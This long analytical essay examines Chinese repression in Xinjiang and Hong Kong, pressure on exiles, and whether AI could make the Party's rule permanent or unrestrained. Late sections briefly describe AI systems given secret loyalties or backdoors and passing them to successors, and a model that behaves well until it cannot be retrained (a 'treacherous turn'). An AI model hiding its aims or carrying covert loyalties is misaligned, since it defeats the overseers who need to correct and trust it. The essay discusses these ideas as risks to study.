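The app listed 36 types of people for special attention, including unofficial imams, people who had given up their smartphones, and people who seldom used their front door. It also treated 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious. A woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Inzhu said police found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He told them the phone had come with it installed, and she sent him the receipt they asked for, but they took him to a camp soon afterwards. Human Rights Watch concluded that many, perhaps most, of the behaviours the system looked for had no clear connection with terrorism.

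The authorities used software for most of the surveillance, since police could not have tracked a whole region's fuel purchases and phone signals by hand. The software was not very intelligent, and much of it seemed to follow simple rules of the form "if this happens, investigate that person". Officials had to do nearly everything else. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 of them to visit and monitor households, and one complained that his colleagues' eyes were red with fatigue. The app scored officials on their work, and those who seemed disloyal risked detention themselves.

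The software had no authority to detain anyone, and officials could clear a person it had flagged, but they had little reason to take that risk. According to a leaked police bulletin, the system listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and placed another 706 in criminal detention, together about two-thirds of those listed.

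Human Rights Watch could not examine the central system, which may have been more sophisticated than the app. The copy of the app it studied also dates from November 2017, so it is little evidence of what the police could do with current AI.

### How many people China detained

Nobody outside the Chinese government has a full count of the detainees. Chinese Human Rights Defenders, a campaign group, interviewed eight Uyghurs in 2018 about how many people in their villages had gone to camps, and scaled up their answers to estimate a total of about a million. The German researcher Adrian Zenz reached a similar number from a leaked table, apparently compiled by the Xinjiang police, that showed 892,000 people in camps in 68 counties in early 2018. He later used other local documents to estimate that there were between 900,000 and 1.8 million detainees.

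Eight interviews are a very small sample, and Zenz could not prove that the table was genuine. Better evidence came in 2022, when a hacker released police records from Konasheher county, near the city of Kashgar. They show that more than 22,000 people, over 12 per cent of the county's adults, were in camps, detention centres or prisons in 2017 and 2018. The same rate among all of Xinjiang's Turkic Muslims would give about a million detainees. That estimate may be too high, because the campaign was harshest in the south, where Konasheher is.

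Most of these estimates are for a single moment, so the number of people who passed through the camps must be higher. Prisons add to the total. Xinjiang's prosecutors charged about 540,000 people between 2017 and 2021, though that includes ordinary crimes. A million camp inmates is a reasonable estimate, but it could be wrong by several hundred thousand. The evidence for mass detention is much stronger than the evidence for any exact number, because satellite images of the camps, official building contracts, leaked files and former inmates' accounts all support it.

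### The UN assessment and China's reply

Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human rights commissioner, asked for unrestricted access to Xinjiang in September 2018. Three years later she reported no progress, according to *Breaking down the UN's Xinjiang report*, an explainer by the International Service for Human Rights. She visited China in May 2022 under tight restrictions, and her office published its findings on 31 August, the last day of her term.

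The UN Human Rights Office's assessment of Xinjiang, OHCHR (2022), responded to allegations that the UN had been receiving since late 2017. It relied particularly on China's own laws, policies, data and statements, and also on interviews with 40 people, 26 of whom had been detained or had worked in facilities in Xinjiang since 2016. It concluded that the detentions were arbitrary and discriminatory and might amount to crimes against humanity. According to a UN news report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China* (2022), the office also found the allegations of torture, forced medical treatment and sexual violence credible. The assessment did not estimate the number of detainees or use the word "genocide", which the US government had applied to the campaign in 2021.

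China published a reply that blamed the assessment on lies by "anti-China forces". It described the camps as vocational schools that taught Mandarin, law and job skills to people influenced by extremists. According to New Lines Institute's *The Evolution of China's 'Preventive Counterterrorism' in Xinjiang*, Beijing argues that it detects early signs of radicalisation and educates people before they commit an attack. Officials also say that Xinjiang has had no terrorist attack since December 2016.

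The militant attacks did happen, and some Uyghurs joined armed groups in Syria. The claim that the camps were schools is much less credible. In August 2018 a Chinese official told a UN committee that there were no re-education centres, and two months later Xinjiang changed its regulations to authorise them. The leaked police records include orders to shoot inmates who tried to escape.

In December 2019 officials announced that all the trainees had graduated. Visitors have since found many camps closed or converted and fewer checkpoints on the streets, and the government promotes Xinjiang to tourists. But the authorities had moved many people into the ordinary prison system. Terrorism-related sentences on a leaked list from Konasheher averaged nine years. At that length, many people convicted in 2017 and 2018 would still be in prison in 2026 or just leaving it.

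In August 2024 the UN human rights office said that many of the problematic laws and policies in Xinjiang remained in place. Xi Jinping visited Urumqi in September 2025 for the region's 70th anniversary and praised its stability. In March 2026 the national legislature passed a law on ethnic unity that gives Mandarin priority over minority languages. Outsiders do not know how many people are still detained, because independent investigators cannot travel freely in the region.

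Xinjiang is strong evidence for the prediction that better AI would lead to harsher control within China. With fairly crude software, the Party locked up perhaps a tenth of Uyghur adults, on grounds as weak as foreign travel or having WhatsApp on a phone. It is less clear that the rest of the population would be treated the same way. Police across China are building similar surveillance systems, but the Party has never put a comparable share of the Han majority in camps. It reserved its harshest measures for the Uyghurs, who have a different language and religion and whose loyalty it doubted. If the Party ever governed foreigners, they would resemble the Uyghurs more than the Han in these respects.

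### What China promised Hong Kong

Hong Kong is evidence of how the Party treats its promises. In the Joint Declaration of 1984, a treaty registered with the United Nations, Britain agreed to return the colony in 1997, and China promised it a high degree of autonomy in everything except foreign affairs and defence. Hong Kong would keep its own courts, with the power of final judgment, and its freedoms of speech, the press and assembly. Its own government would maintain public order, its legislature would be elected, and its way of life would remain unchanged for 50 years. The treaty did not promise full democracy, but the Basic Law, the constitution Beijing wrote for the city, made universal suffrage an eventual aim.

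For most of the first two decades, Beijing broadly kept these promises. In 2003 the city's government dropped a security bill after half a million people marched against it. In 2019 a bill to allow extradition to the mainland set off much larger protests, some of them violent. That November, pro-democracy candidates won control of 17 of the 18 district councils.

The national legislature in Beijing then bypassed Hong Kong's and imposed the National Security Law on 30 June 2020. The law created the crimes of secession, subversion, terrorist activities and collusion with foreign forces, with penalties of up to life in prison. It also allowed mainland security agents to work in the city beyond the jurisdiction of its courts and gave Hong Kong's leader the power to select the judges for security cases. In 2021 Beijing cut the directly elected share of Hong Kong's legislature from half to 20 of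 90 seats and began to screen all candidates.

Hong Kong's legislature, which had no opposition, unanimously passed the Safeguarding National Security Ordinance in March 2024. It added offences such as external interference and raised the maximum sentence for sedition from two years to seven, or ten if foreigners are involved. *香港國安法公佈實施6年以來394人涉危害國安被捕* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong China News Agency, lists further rules from May 2025 that protect Beijing's security office in the city, and a March 2026 revision of the rules on police powers.

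### Arrests and trials

Hong Kong publishes more about its security cases than Xinjiang does, and reporters can attend many of the trials. The Standard's *Hong Kong marks six years of National Security Law with 394 arrests* (2026) reports that by early April 2026 police had arrested 394 people on suspicion of endangering national security, and that prosecutors had charged 208 of them and won convictions against 180. World Journal's *香港國安法上路5年半 共檢控98人定罪78人* (2026) cites a Chinese government white paper that counts 98 prosecutions and 78 convictions up to January 2026. The smaller figures apparently cover only charges under the 2020 law, while the larger ones also include sedition and other security offences.

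These are small numbers for a city of 7.5 million, but the defendants included most of the leading opposition politicians. Police arrested dozens of them in January 2021 for organising or standing in an unofficial primary election. Prosecutors charged 47 with conspiracy to commit subversion because they had planned to win a majority and vote down the government's budget. The courts convicted 45 and sent them to prison for four to ten years.

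Jimmy Lai, who founded the pro-democracy newspaper *Apple Daily*, received the longest sentence. Police arrested him in August 2020, and the paper closed the following June after a second raid and the arrest of its executives. The High Court convicted him in December 2025 of conspiring to collude with foreign forces and to publish seditious material, and sentenced him to 20 years in February 2026. The judges called him the mastermind of a campaign for foreign sanctions and blockades, according to The Straits Times' *China hails HK tycoon Jimmy Lai's 20-year jail term* (2026). He is 78 and would be 96 when released.

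Global Voices' *Hong Kong media tycoon Jimmy Lai receives a 20-year jail sentence* (2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights commissioner, called for the verdict to be quashed as incompatible with international law. Hong Kong's government insists that the case had nothing to do with press freedom. Lai's lawyers told AP (2026) that he had decided not to appeal but gave no reason. The government is also trying to take $15.71 million of his assets. His lawyers argued that this would be an extra punishment outside the scope of the security law, and the judges have postponed their ruling by up to six months, according to The News International's *Jimmy Lai asset seizure gets postponed* (2026).

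Hong Kong's courts still have some independence. In February 2026 the Court of Appeal threw out Lai's earlier fraud conviction, calling the trial judge's reasoning "unsupportable" (AP, *A Hong Kong Court Quashes Fraud Conviction of Ex-Media Mogul Jimmy Lai*, 2026). In August it allowed 11 of the politicians from the primary election case to appeal to the city's highest court. But Beijing can override a security judgment by issuing its own interpretation of the law, as the blogger biglychee points out in *In the courts* (2026). After the highest court allowed Lai a British barrister, Beijing issued an interpretation that let a government committee keep the barrister out.

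Beijing says the security laws saved the arrangement it promised Hong Kong. Its Ministry of State Security credits them with defeating a foreign plot to use the city to contain China, and cites the city's high rankings for safety and competitiveness. The violence of 2019 did frighten many residents, and most governments would have prosecuted the people who threw petrol bombs. But the violence does not explain why Beijing needed to imprison politicians for planning to vote against a budget.

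### What the broken promise predicts

Britain has said since 2021 that China is in continuing breach of the Joint Declaration. Beijing denies this, but in 2017 a foreign ministry spokesman called the treaty a historical document that no longer had practical significance. The treaty's promises of a free press and local control over public order are very hard to reconcile with the closure of *Apple Daily* and the presence of mainland agents outside the jurisdiction of local courts.

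The Party kept its promise while Hong Kong was most useful to it. In 1997 the city's economy was about 18 per cent the size of the mainland's, and foreign investors relied on its courts. By 2020 the proportion had fallen below 3 per cent. But the 2019 protests had also given Beijing a new reason to act, so we can't tell from the timing whether the Party broke its promise more because it needed Hong Kong less or because it feared the unrest.

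Beijing also faced fairly limited consequences for breaking its promise. The United States sanctioned officials and ended Hong Kong's special trade status, but nobody could force Beijing to restore the city's autonomy. John Burns, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, told The Straits Times after Lai's sentencing that he expected nothing from the West beyond public statements. A Party with a decisive advantage would have even less reason to worry about the consequences of breaking a promise.

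China has kept some other promises as it has grown stronger, including its border treaties with Russia and the Central Asian states, even though it could put far more pressure on Tajikistan today than when the two countries settled their border. The Joint Declaration was unusual because it limited how the Party could treat people on territory it considered its own. Hong Kong is therefore a poor guide to whether China would respect another country's borders, but a much better guide to whether the Party would keep guarantees of local self-government in a place it had taken over. Beijing has offered Taiwan a version of Hong Kong's arrangement.

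### Reaching people in other countries

Xinjiang and Hong Kong were under Chinese sovereignty when the crackdowns began, so by themselves they show only how the Party treats people it already rules. Its pursuit of people who have left is better evidence of its intentions abroad.

Under Article 38 of the National Security Law, Hong Kong can prosecute anyone for acts committed anywhere in the world, including foreigners who have never been to the city. Between July 2023 and July 2025, Hong Kong police offered rewards for the arrest of 34 activists overseas. The rewards are HK$1 million (about $128,000) each for 19 of them and HK$200,000 each for the rest. The 34 include Joey Siu, an American citizen, and Kevin Yam, an Australian lawyer.

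According to World Journal, Beijing defends its warrants for Hong Kong activists in a white paper by pointing out that many countries apply their security laws abroad. But democracies mostly use such laws against spies and terrorists, while several of the activists are wanted for giving speeches or asking foreign governments for sanctions.

The authorities also put pressure on relatives. According to a headline listed beside The Standard's *China protests US alert over security rules change in HK*, police called in a family member of one wanted activist for questioning in August 2025. In February 2026 a Hong Kong court convicted the father of another wanted activist, Anna Kwok, who lives in the United States, for trying to withdraw money from her insurance policy. Human Rights Watch describes the same method in Xinjiang, where police detained a student's mother and brother for using a SIM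 card to call her abroad. According to Freedom House, an American research group, China was responsible for more than a fifth of the physical attacks, detentions and deportations of exiles that the group recorded worldwide between 2014 and 2024.

The campaign against exiles also continues inside Hong Kong. In November 2026 Joshua Wong, already in prison for the primary election, was sentenced to another ten years for collusion. The Standard's *Chris Tang strongly condemns foreign attacks after Joshua Wong's 10-year sentence* (2026) reports that Hong Kong's security secretary named the exile Nathan Law, one of the 34, as Wong's fellow culprit and blamed Wong for lobbying the United States before the security law existed. Wong is appealing, according to ABC News' *Joshua Wong appeals his 10-year prison term in Hong Kong* (2026).

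This pressure works better on weaker countries. The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia suspended their extradition agreements with Hong Kong in 2020, and none of them has handed over a wanted activist. Thailand, by contrast, deported 40 Uyghurs to China in February 2025, though other countries had offered to take them. A Thai deputy minister said that sending them elsewhere could have led to Chinese retaliation.

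A decisive advantage would put Britain and the United States in Thailand's position. The bounties already show some of what the Party would then demand: the arrest of named people and an end to campaigns for sanctions. It might also demand limits on what British and American newspapers publish about Xinjiang. Each demand would reduce another country's freedom to govern itself. But the demands so far concern China's own critics and do not suggest that the Party wants to decide how Britain runs its hospitals. They fit the forecast based on regime security better than a plan to govern the world.

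### Whether a Party without threats would relax

Sheena Chestnut Greitens, Myunghee Lee and Emir Yazici argue in *Counterterrorism and Preventive Repression*, a 2020 article in *International Security*, that the Party acted in Xinjiang because it felt threatened. They think it switched from arresting suspects to mass detention in 2017 because it had learned between 2014 and 2016 of contacts between Uyghurs and militant groups in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, and feared that terrorism would spread into China. They do not claim that the danger was as great as the Party believed, or that it justified the camps.

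Matthew Robertson disputes this in *Counterterrorism or Cultural Genocide?* (2020). The secret speeches in which Xi warned of fighters returning from Syria date from April and May 2014, before most of the contacts that supposedly alarmed him and three years before the mass detentions. Chen Quanguo's arrival explains the timing at least as well. Greitens and her co-authors object that nobody knows whether Chen made the policy or carried it out, but Robertson replies that their explanation also depends on private decisions outsiders cannot see. He adds that counterterrorism does not readily explain why officials destroyed graves, ended teaching in Uyghur and singled out intellectuals. The Party had also tried to re-educate Tibetans and Falun Gong followers without any fear of terrorism.

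Robertson's examples weaken the argument that terrorism caused the repression, but not the broader argument that fear did. Tibetans had rebelled in 1959, and 10,000 Falun Gong followers had gathered outside the leadership's compound in 1999, a few months before the Party banned the movement. The Party considered both groups dangerous. It seems to treat a separate identity or a large independent organisation as a threat even when nobody is planning violence.

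Hong Kong fits the broader explanation well. The Party left the city largely alone for years and imposed the security law only after mass protests and an election that democrats won. If fear drove both crackdowns, a Party with no enemies left might relax. It could release prisoners and allow a freer press, since no foreign power could use either against it.

Events after the threats subsided give little support to this hope. By Beijing's account, the last terrorist attack in Xinjiang took place in December 2016, a few months before the camps began to fill. Hong Kong has had no mass protests since 2020, but its government has passed a second security law, tightened the police rules and brought new charges against a man already in prison. On the sixth anniversary of the 2020 law, it said the struggle to safeguard national security had not ceased. The main sign of relaxation is the closure of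 many camps, but this came while China was under foreign criticism that a Party with a decisive advantage could ignore.

Party leaders would probably answer that the controls are the reason for the calm, and that removing them would bring the trouble back. That belief is hard to disprove from inside the system, since every quiet year seems to confirm it. It also fits Xi's approach to security. According to Greitens's testimony for the Senate Armed Services Committee, the Politburo approved China's first national security strategy, based on Xi's ideas, in January 2015. The approach aims to prevent threats from developing, so officials can act without first finding an actual threat.

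A decisive advantage would protect the Party from foreign armies, but its leaders would still not know what every citizen was thinking. Better AI could help them identify opponents more accurately, which might let them detain fewer people. But it could also reveal much private discontent that they had never noticed. In Xinjiang, where the authorities collected more information than anywhere else in China, they used it to find more suspects.

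## Whether AI can replace the people who carry out repression

In Xinjiang, software picked out suspects, but the Party still needed huge numbers of officials to visit homes, question families and guard the camps. Every dictatorship has depended on people like these, and they can refuse orders, do the work badly or change sides. Aschenbrenner's claim that AI could make a dictatorship permanent assumes that machines would end this dependence.

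*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) applies the same reasoning to the supporters who run the state for a dictator. These supporters can also abandon or overthrow him, but if obedient AI did their work, he would no longer have to keep them content.

Refusals to carry out repression have helped end dictatorships. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany, past thousands of police and soldiers whose commanders chose not to stop them. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In August 1991, a KGB commando unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed within three days. The Party faced the same danger in May 1989, when Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army against protesters in Beijing. A court martial sentenced him to five years in prison, and other commanders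 obeyed. A single refusal is therefore rarely enough. Refusals prevent repression when many people refuse together, or when a ruler holds back because he expects them to.

Informers, prosecutors, censors and soldiers do very different work, and AI has advanced much further in some of these jobs than in others.

### Watching

Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that Chinese surveillance depends more on organisation than on technology. He estimates, largely from material that local governments and police forces published, that roughly 1 per cent of the population, more than ten million people, act as informers. That is about the same proportion as in East Germany in its last years. The Party can recruit and supervise so many because it has branches in workplaces, universities and neighbourhoods, which most dictatorships lack.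 It built much of this network before it had good cameras or software.

Pei's evidence comes from a period when only a person could follow a conversation and judge whether it mattered. A language model can now read every message on a network and pick out the suspicious ones, which is a large part of what an informer does. It has no access to what two friends say on a walk with their phones at home, so informers will probably remain useful for such conversations. However, police in Xinjiang have already treated giving up a smartphone as suspicious.

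In *AI-tocracy*, a study of facial recognition, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) provide the best measurement of what AI adds to policing. They took 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a global database of news events. They then searched almost three million government contracts and found about 28,000 that police and other security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies. One contract, with a police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system that covered at least 30 million people.

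Unrest led security agencies to buy more facial recognition technology and surveillance cameras. When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), the agencies' purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

It is harder to find out whether the purchases worked. Police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people gather but which the police cannot control. They calculated how much unrest each prefecture's weather would normally produce when there was also unrest elsewhere in China, and then estimated an equation of this form:

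unrest = a × (AI already bought) + b × (weather that favours unrest) + c × (AI already bought × weather that favours unrest) + other factors

A negative c means that favourable weather produces less unrest where the police own more AI. In the main estimate b was 0.92 and c was −0.23, so one standard deviation more AI reduced the effect of the weather by a quarter. The reduction was at least half where police had also bought many cameras. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, and neither did AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools. These last two results make it less likely that the reduction came from modern, competent government rather than from police AI.

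The main estimate of c is only weakly statistically significant, though it is more significant in some versions of the calculation and when cameras are included. The news database counts demands and threats as well as street protests, so the result may partly reflect people becoming more careful about what they said in public. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

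They found that a year after buying facial recognition, police forces were hiring significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. AI was replacing some of the people who watch the streets, but it also created a need for skilled people to interpret its results. A dictator with fewer police depends on fewer people, but each of them may be harder to replace.

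The purchases also paid for better tools. Companies that won a security contract after local unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years than they otherwise would have, an increase of nearly 50%. Many were for commercial customers, so spending on repression helped the wider AI industry.

Police have since begun to add language models. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that many local police forces announced in 2025 that they had adopted DeepSeek. One county in Gansu province said its system analysed suspects' movements and vehicles to help decide where to send officers. Such announcements may be exaggerated, and Ryan and colleagues think this use of generative AI is still at an early stage. People also have to act on the results. A police newspaper reported in 2020 that the system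 in Hangzhou had recognised a fugitive on the street and that officers had arrested him within 17 minutes.

### Judging

Prosecutors in Shanghai use a program called the 206 System, which combines records from the police, prosecutors and courts. Two academics with inside access found that its advice on arrest, detention and bail drew on more than 50 variables, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants what the system recommended but did not fully disclose its data, methods or accuracy.

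A newer system in Shanghai, which uses language models, also recommends sentences. If it recommends prosecution and the prosecutor wants to drop the case, or if it recommends prison and he prefers probation, he must explain why and complete a form for a senior official to approve. Both examples come from an official description that Ryan and colleagues quote, and both involve a prosecutor who wants to be lenient.

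AI can therefore weaken the human check without replacing anyone. A prosecutor who let protesters go could once hide those decisions among thousands of routine ones. Software that compares every decision with its recommendation would expose him quickly. Shirking is much more common than open mutiny, and AI that supervises officials may prevent more of it than AI that replaces them.

China's Supreme People's Court says that AI will only assist judges and never decide a case. In Shenzhen, software drafts judgments in civil and commercial suits for a judge to confirm, and the city plans to extend it to all cases. This review is a safeguard only if judges are willing to reject the drafts. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems in China, Russia, Israel, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, and found that human oversight can become meaningless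 when the people using a system don't follow its safeguards. Chinese judges were already a weak check, since they acquitted only 418 people in 2024. Automation would remove more discretion from the police and prosecutors, who decide which cases reach a court, than from judges.

### Censoring and persuading

AI does much of China's online censorship. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have built systems that scan text, images and video and can delete banned material within seconds. They also sell these tools to smaller companies. Baidu's software reviews content first, and people handle satire, coded language and anything else that depends on context.

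Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 advertisements for censors and found employers asking for "political acumen" and a feel for the news. What the Party forbids also keeps changing, and software trained on last month's decisions may miss a joke that has only just become off-limits. Companies also need people to review posts in Uyghur and Tibetan because most commercial models handle those languages poorly, although the state is funding models for minority languages.

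This dependence will probably shrink. Baidu feeds its reviewers' decisions back into training, so the censors are helping to build the system that would replace them. But a dictator has more reason to fear other enforcers. If every censor stopped work for a day, the Party would be embarrassed and might face protests, but it would still have its police and army.

Propaganda and intimidation have needed many people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese campaign against critics abroad, which the company discovered because a law enforcement official was using ChatGPT as a diary. *OpenAI uncovers global Chinese intimidation operation through one official’s use of ChatGPT* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that the campaign appeared to involve hundreds of operators and thousands of fake accounts. The operators posed as American immigration officials to frighten one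 dissident and published a false obituary of another. OpenAI's investigator, Ben Nimmo, called such operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained" (Axios, *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says*, 2026).

An earlier group used ChatGPT to edit code and write sales pitches for a tool that searched foreign social media for calls to protest against China. Engadget's *OpenAI bans Chinese accounts using ChatGPT to edit code* reports that its members seemed to type their requests by hand during Chinese office hours. The accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) went further and asked for code that would log in automatically and manage interactions across several platforms. They also asked for help polishing their work reports, which suggests that they still answered to human bosses.

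OpenAI can see only what people do with its own products. An operation that ran entirely on Chinese models would not appear in its reports, so the cases it finds probably make this work look more dependent on people than it is.

### Using force

A dictator's survival depends most on the people who use force, and AI has replaced very few of them. Police in the city of Jiujiang had more than 560 drones in 2024, covering 4,200 square kilometres, but used them for reconnaissance. No country is known to have machines that could clear a square of protesters, arrest thousands of people and guard them in prison without human help.

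But a ruler might not need to replace everyone. The Party brought roughly 200,000 troops to Beijing to suppress the 1989 protests. If drones allowed 2,000 carefully chosen soldiers to do the same job, the leadership could pay them well, watch them closely and ignore the opinions of the rest of the army. Soldiers' power to refuse orders would then weaken long before robots could do everything a soldier does.

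Like soldiers and police, civilian workers can bring down a government. Engineers maintain the drones, and other workers run the power stations, data centres and chip factories, so a strike by enough of them could disable an automated army. To be safe from such a strike, the Party would need robots that could run much of the economy in addition to its security forces. Present AI cannot provide them, but the superintelligence that Aschenbrenner expects probably could, given time to build them. His argument is therefore much stronger for a Party with a decisive advantage than for the Party today.

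### Whether the ruler would know what was happening

Some critics think AI would make a dictator more confident without making him better informed. In "Spirals of Delusion", a 2022 article in *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace note that citizens hide their opinions from a dictator and officials tell him what he wants to hear. AI can study what people do without asking them, but it learns from data that censorship and fear have already distorted. If the ruler trusts its conclusions because they seem objective, he makes worse decisions, people have more to hide, and the data become less reliable.

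Chinese rules give this argument some support. A 2025 national standard requires generative AI providers to exclude any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the material is "illegal or undesirable". A model trained this way would have less information about people's complaints than an ordinary user who saw the posts before the censors did.

The Party could avoid part of the problem by training a private model on what the censors remove. It also has records of purchases, journeys and private messages, which are harder to fake than answers to a survey. But people who know the state is watching may also change what they buy, where they go and what they write. The training examples can mislead too. If police trained a model on the people they had sent to camps in Xinjiang, it would learn to predict whom the police detain rather than who is disloyal, because many of those people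 had done nothing disloyal.

Some tasks don't require the ruler to understand public opinion. Facial recognition can identify protesters without information about why they are protesting, which may be why it reduced unrest despite China's censorship.

A misinformed dictatorship can also survive its mistakes. During the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests. The state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved, but the Party stayed in power. Farrell and his co-authors' argument is a good reason to expect a Party with powerful AI to make disastrous decisions, perhaps in foreign policy too. It is a much weaker reason to expect the Party to fall, especially if its soldiers were machines.

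### Whether the machines would obey, and whom

Governments discipline their enforcers with threats. Scott Veitch, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, points out that this would not work on autonomous AI, because sanctions neither motivate nor affect it. His *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI is becoming a power that no legal system can hold to account, and that authoritarian states are as exposed to it as democracies.

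A dictator has other ways to control software, however. He can order engineers to test it, retrain it or switch it off, without needing a court's permission. If these methods failed, the Party would face the loss of control that Tegmark warns of. The forecast of a permanent Party dictatorship therefore assumes that Chinese engineers can make very powerful AI reliably obedient.

Even if AI could replace the people who carry out repression, it would still have to obey someone. MacAskill and Moorhouse think automated armies could make coups more likely. Plotters might gain control of them through political manoeuvring, a cyberattack, a backdoor or instructions planted by an insider. A leader already in office could also use them to seize powers he was not supposed to have, and a leading AI company might build its own force.

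A conventional coup needs the help of many officers, any of whom might report the plot, but a coup in a country with an automated army might need only a few engineers. In their 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar add that developers could give AI systems a secret loyalty to one person. If those systems helped build their successors, they might pass the loyalty on.

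To guard against this, Xi could divide the machines among rival agencies, require several officials to approve an order, or have inspectors look for hidden instructions. But each of these measures gives some power back to people who could refuse or conspire. If he kept sole control instead, his death or illness might leave nobody with clear authority over the machines, and he has not named a successor.

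Automation would protect the leadership from the population and most of the army, but not from a coup by a small circle of insiders. Permanent rule by Xi, or even by the Party as it now exists, is therefore less likely than the simplest version of the argument implies. Ordinary Chinese people would gain little from such a coup, because whoever won it would inherit the same machines.

### Whether a secure Party would relax

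The hope that repression would fade along with the Party's fears rests partly on the drawbacks of repression for the government itself. Censorship and mass policing are expensive, discourage talented people and deprive leaders of honest advice. A government accepts these drawbacks because a small protest might grow into a revolution. If everyone knew that no revolution could succeed, a critical article or a peaceful march would be harmless. The Party could let people say what they liked and use small drones to stop anyone who turned to violence.

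Two communist governments became considerably less repressive after their most violent rulers died, while still firmly in control. Stalin's successors released more than a million prisoners within months of his death in 1953. After Mao's death in 1976, the Party ended his mass political campaigns and gave people much more freedom over their work and private lives.

But AI might remove the reasons these leaders had for loosening control. Many of them had feared for their own lives under the old ruler, and some, including Deng Xiaoping, had been victims of his purges. They also needed workers, managers and scientists to cooperate in reviving their economies. A leadership whose machines did most of the work would have less to gain from its people's goodwill. Both governments also set limits on this loosening. The Party tolerated much more private freedom under Deng, but sent in the army when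 students demanded political change.

Other dictatorships have stayed harsh even when their opponents were very weak. North Korea has had no known nationwide uprising in decades, yet a 2020 law allows the death penalty for distributing South Korean films and television. The Chinese Communist Party also kept its new powers during the calm that followed the crackdowns in Xinjiang and Hong Kong.

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance systems. Local governments then spent more on public security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a government that cannot identify its opponents has to keep the whole population fairly content, but once it can identify them, it can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

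The counties Xu studied were in a state that still feared revolt, so his results don't show what a completely secure Party would do. North Korea is an imperfect example for the same reason, since its leaders fear South Korea and the United States. No government has ever been certain that nobody could overthrow it. Even so, the evidence suggests that easier surveillance leads to more repression, at least while a government still has something to fear, as a Party worried about coups would.

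Repression also has motives other than fear. Officials who destroy graves or suppress a minority language may want everyone to share one national culture, and they could pursue that aim more thoroughly if nobody could resist. Security officials have budgets and careers to protect, so they have an interest in finding new threats.

A secure Party would probably rely less on mass detention, and people might gain some freedom to complain about local officials or to live as they wished in private. The Party seems much less likely to allow independent parties, unions or newspapers, because these would let people organise.

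## Whether past restraint would survive overwhelming power

A Party that no longer feared its own people would still have to decide how to treat other countries. The case for expecting restraint rests mostly on how it has treated them so far, while the strongest of them could retaliate. Some states are peaceful because they want little from others and some because they are too weak to take what they want, but both behave much the same until the balance of power shifts.

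Panickssery's example of a European who judged America harmless in 1895 illustrates the difficulty of predicting a country's behavior from its past restraint. The United States then had almost no army, but three years later it seized Cuba, Puerto Rico and the Philippines from Spain. Panickssery replies that anyone who expects the same of China has to rely on a general view of human nature and government. One of his readers accepted this and answered that a China with a monopoly on superintelligence could take over the world while losing almost nothing, and would "obviously" do it.

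Pessimists often cite the maxim "hide your strength, bide your time", usually credited to Deng Xiaoping. Deng told colleagues after 1989 to keep a low profile, though his successors did more to turn the advice into a slogan. The Chinese phrase, *taoguang yanghui*, is closer to "hide one's light and cultivate obscurity" and does not mention an end to the hiding. But the leadership did move away from the advice as China grew stronger. Hu Jintao amended it in 2009 to call for more active diplomacy, and in 2013 Xi began to speak of "striving for achievement" instead. An article from the Hoover Institution traces Chinese patience to the strategists of the Warring States period, more than two thousand years ago, who advised rulers to advance in steps too small to provoke a fight.

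Researchers who test AI models face a similar problem. A model with aims its developers opposed would have good reason to behave well while they could still retrain it. Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when such a model stops pretending. The comparison is imperfect because the Party would have to keep a plan to dominate the world secret through several changes of leader and among thousands of officials, some of whom defect or leak documents. It is easier to imagine Party leaders who have no secret plan but begin to want more once they can easily get it. Spies could not discover that intention in advance, because nobody would have formed it yet.

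### What different kinds of evidence are worth

A calculation with invented numbers helps to show which evidence can tell the two kinds of state apart. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that China is peaceful by preference and that it is peaceful only from weakness. He then sees it avoid a fight with a stronger power. He would expect this 90 per cent of the time from a state that preferred peace and 80 per cent of the time from one that was merely weak. To update his view, he multiplies his odds by the ratio of those two figures:

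- He starts with odds of 1 to 1.
- After the restraint, the odds are 1 × (0.9 ÷ 0.8) = 1.125 to 1 in favour of preference.
- As a probability, that is 1.125 ÷ 2.125, or about 0.53.

He has learned almost nothing. What he sees next could move him much further:

| Next observation (all figures invented) | Chance if peaceful by preference | Chance if peaceful from weakness | Probability of preference afterwards |
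|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise with a much weaker neighbour | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Coercion of a weaker neighbour | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.22 |

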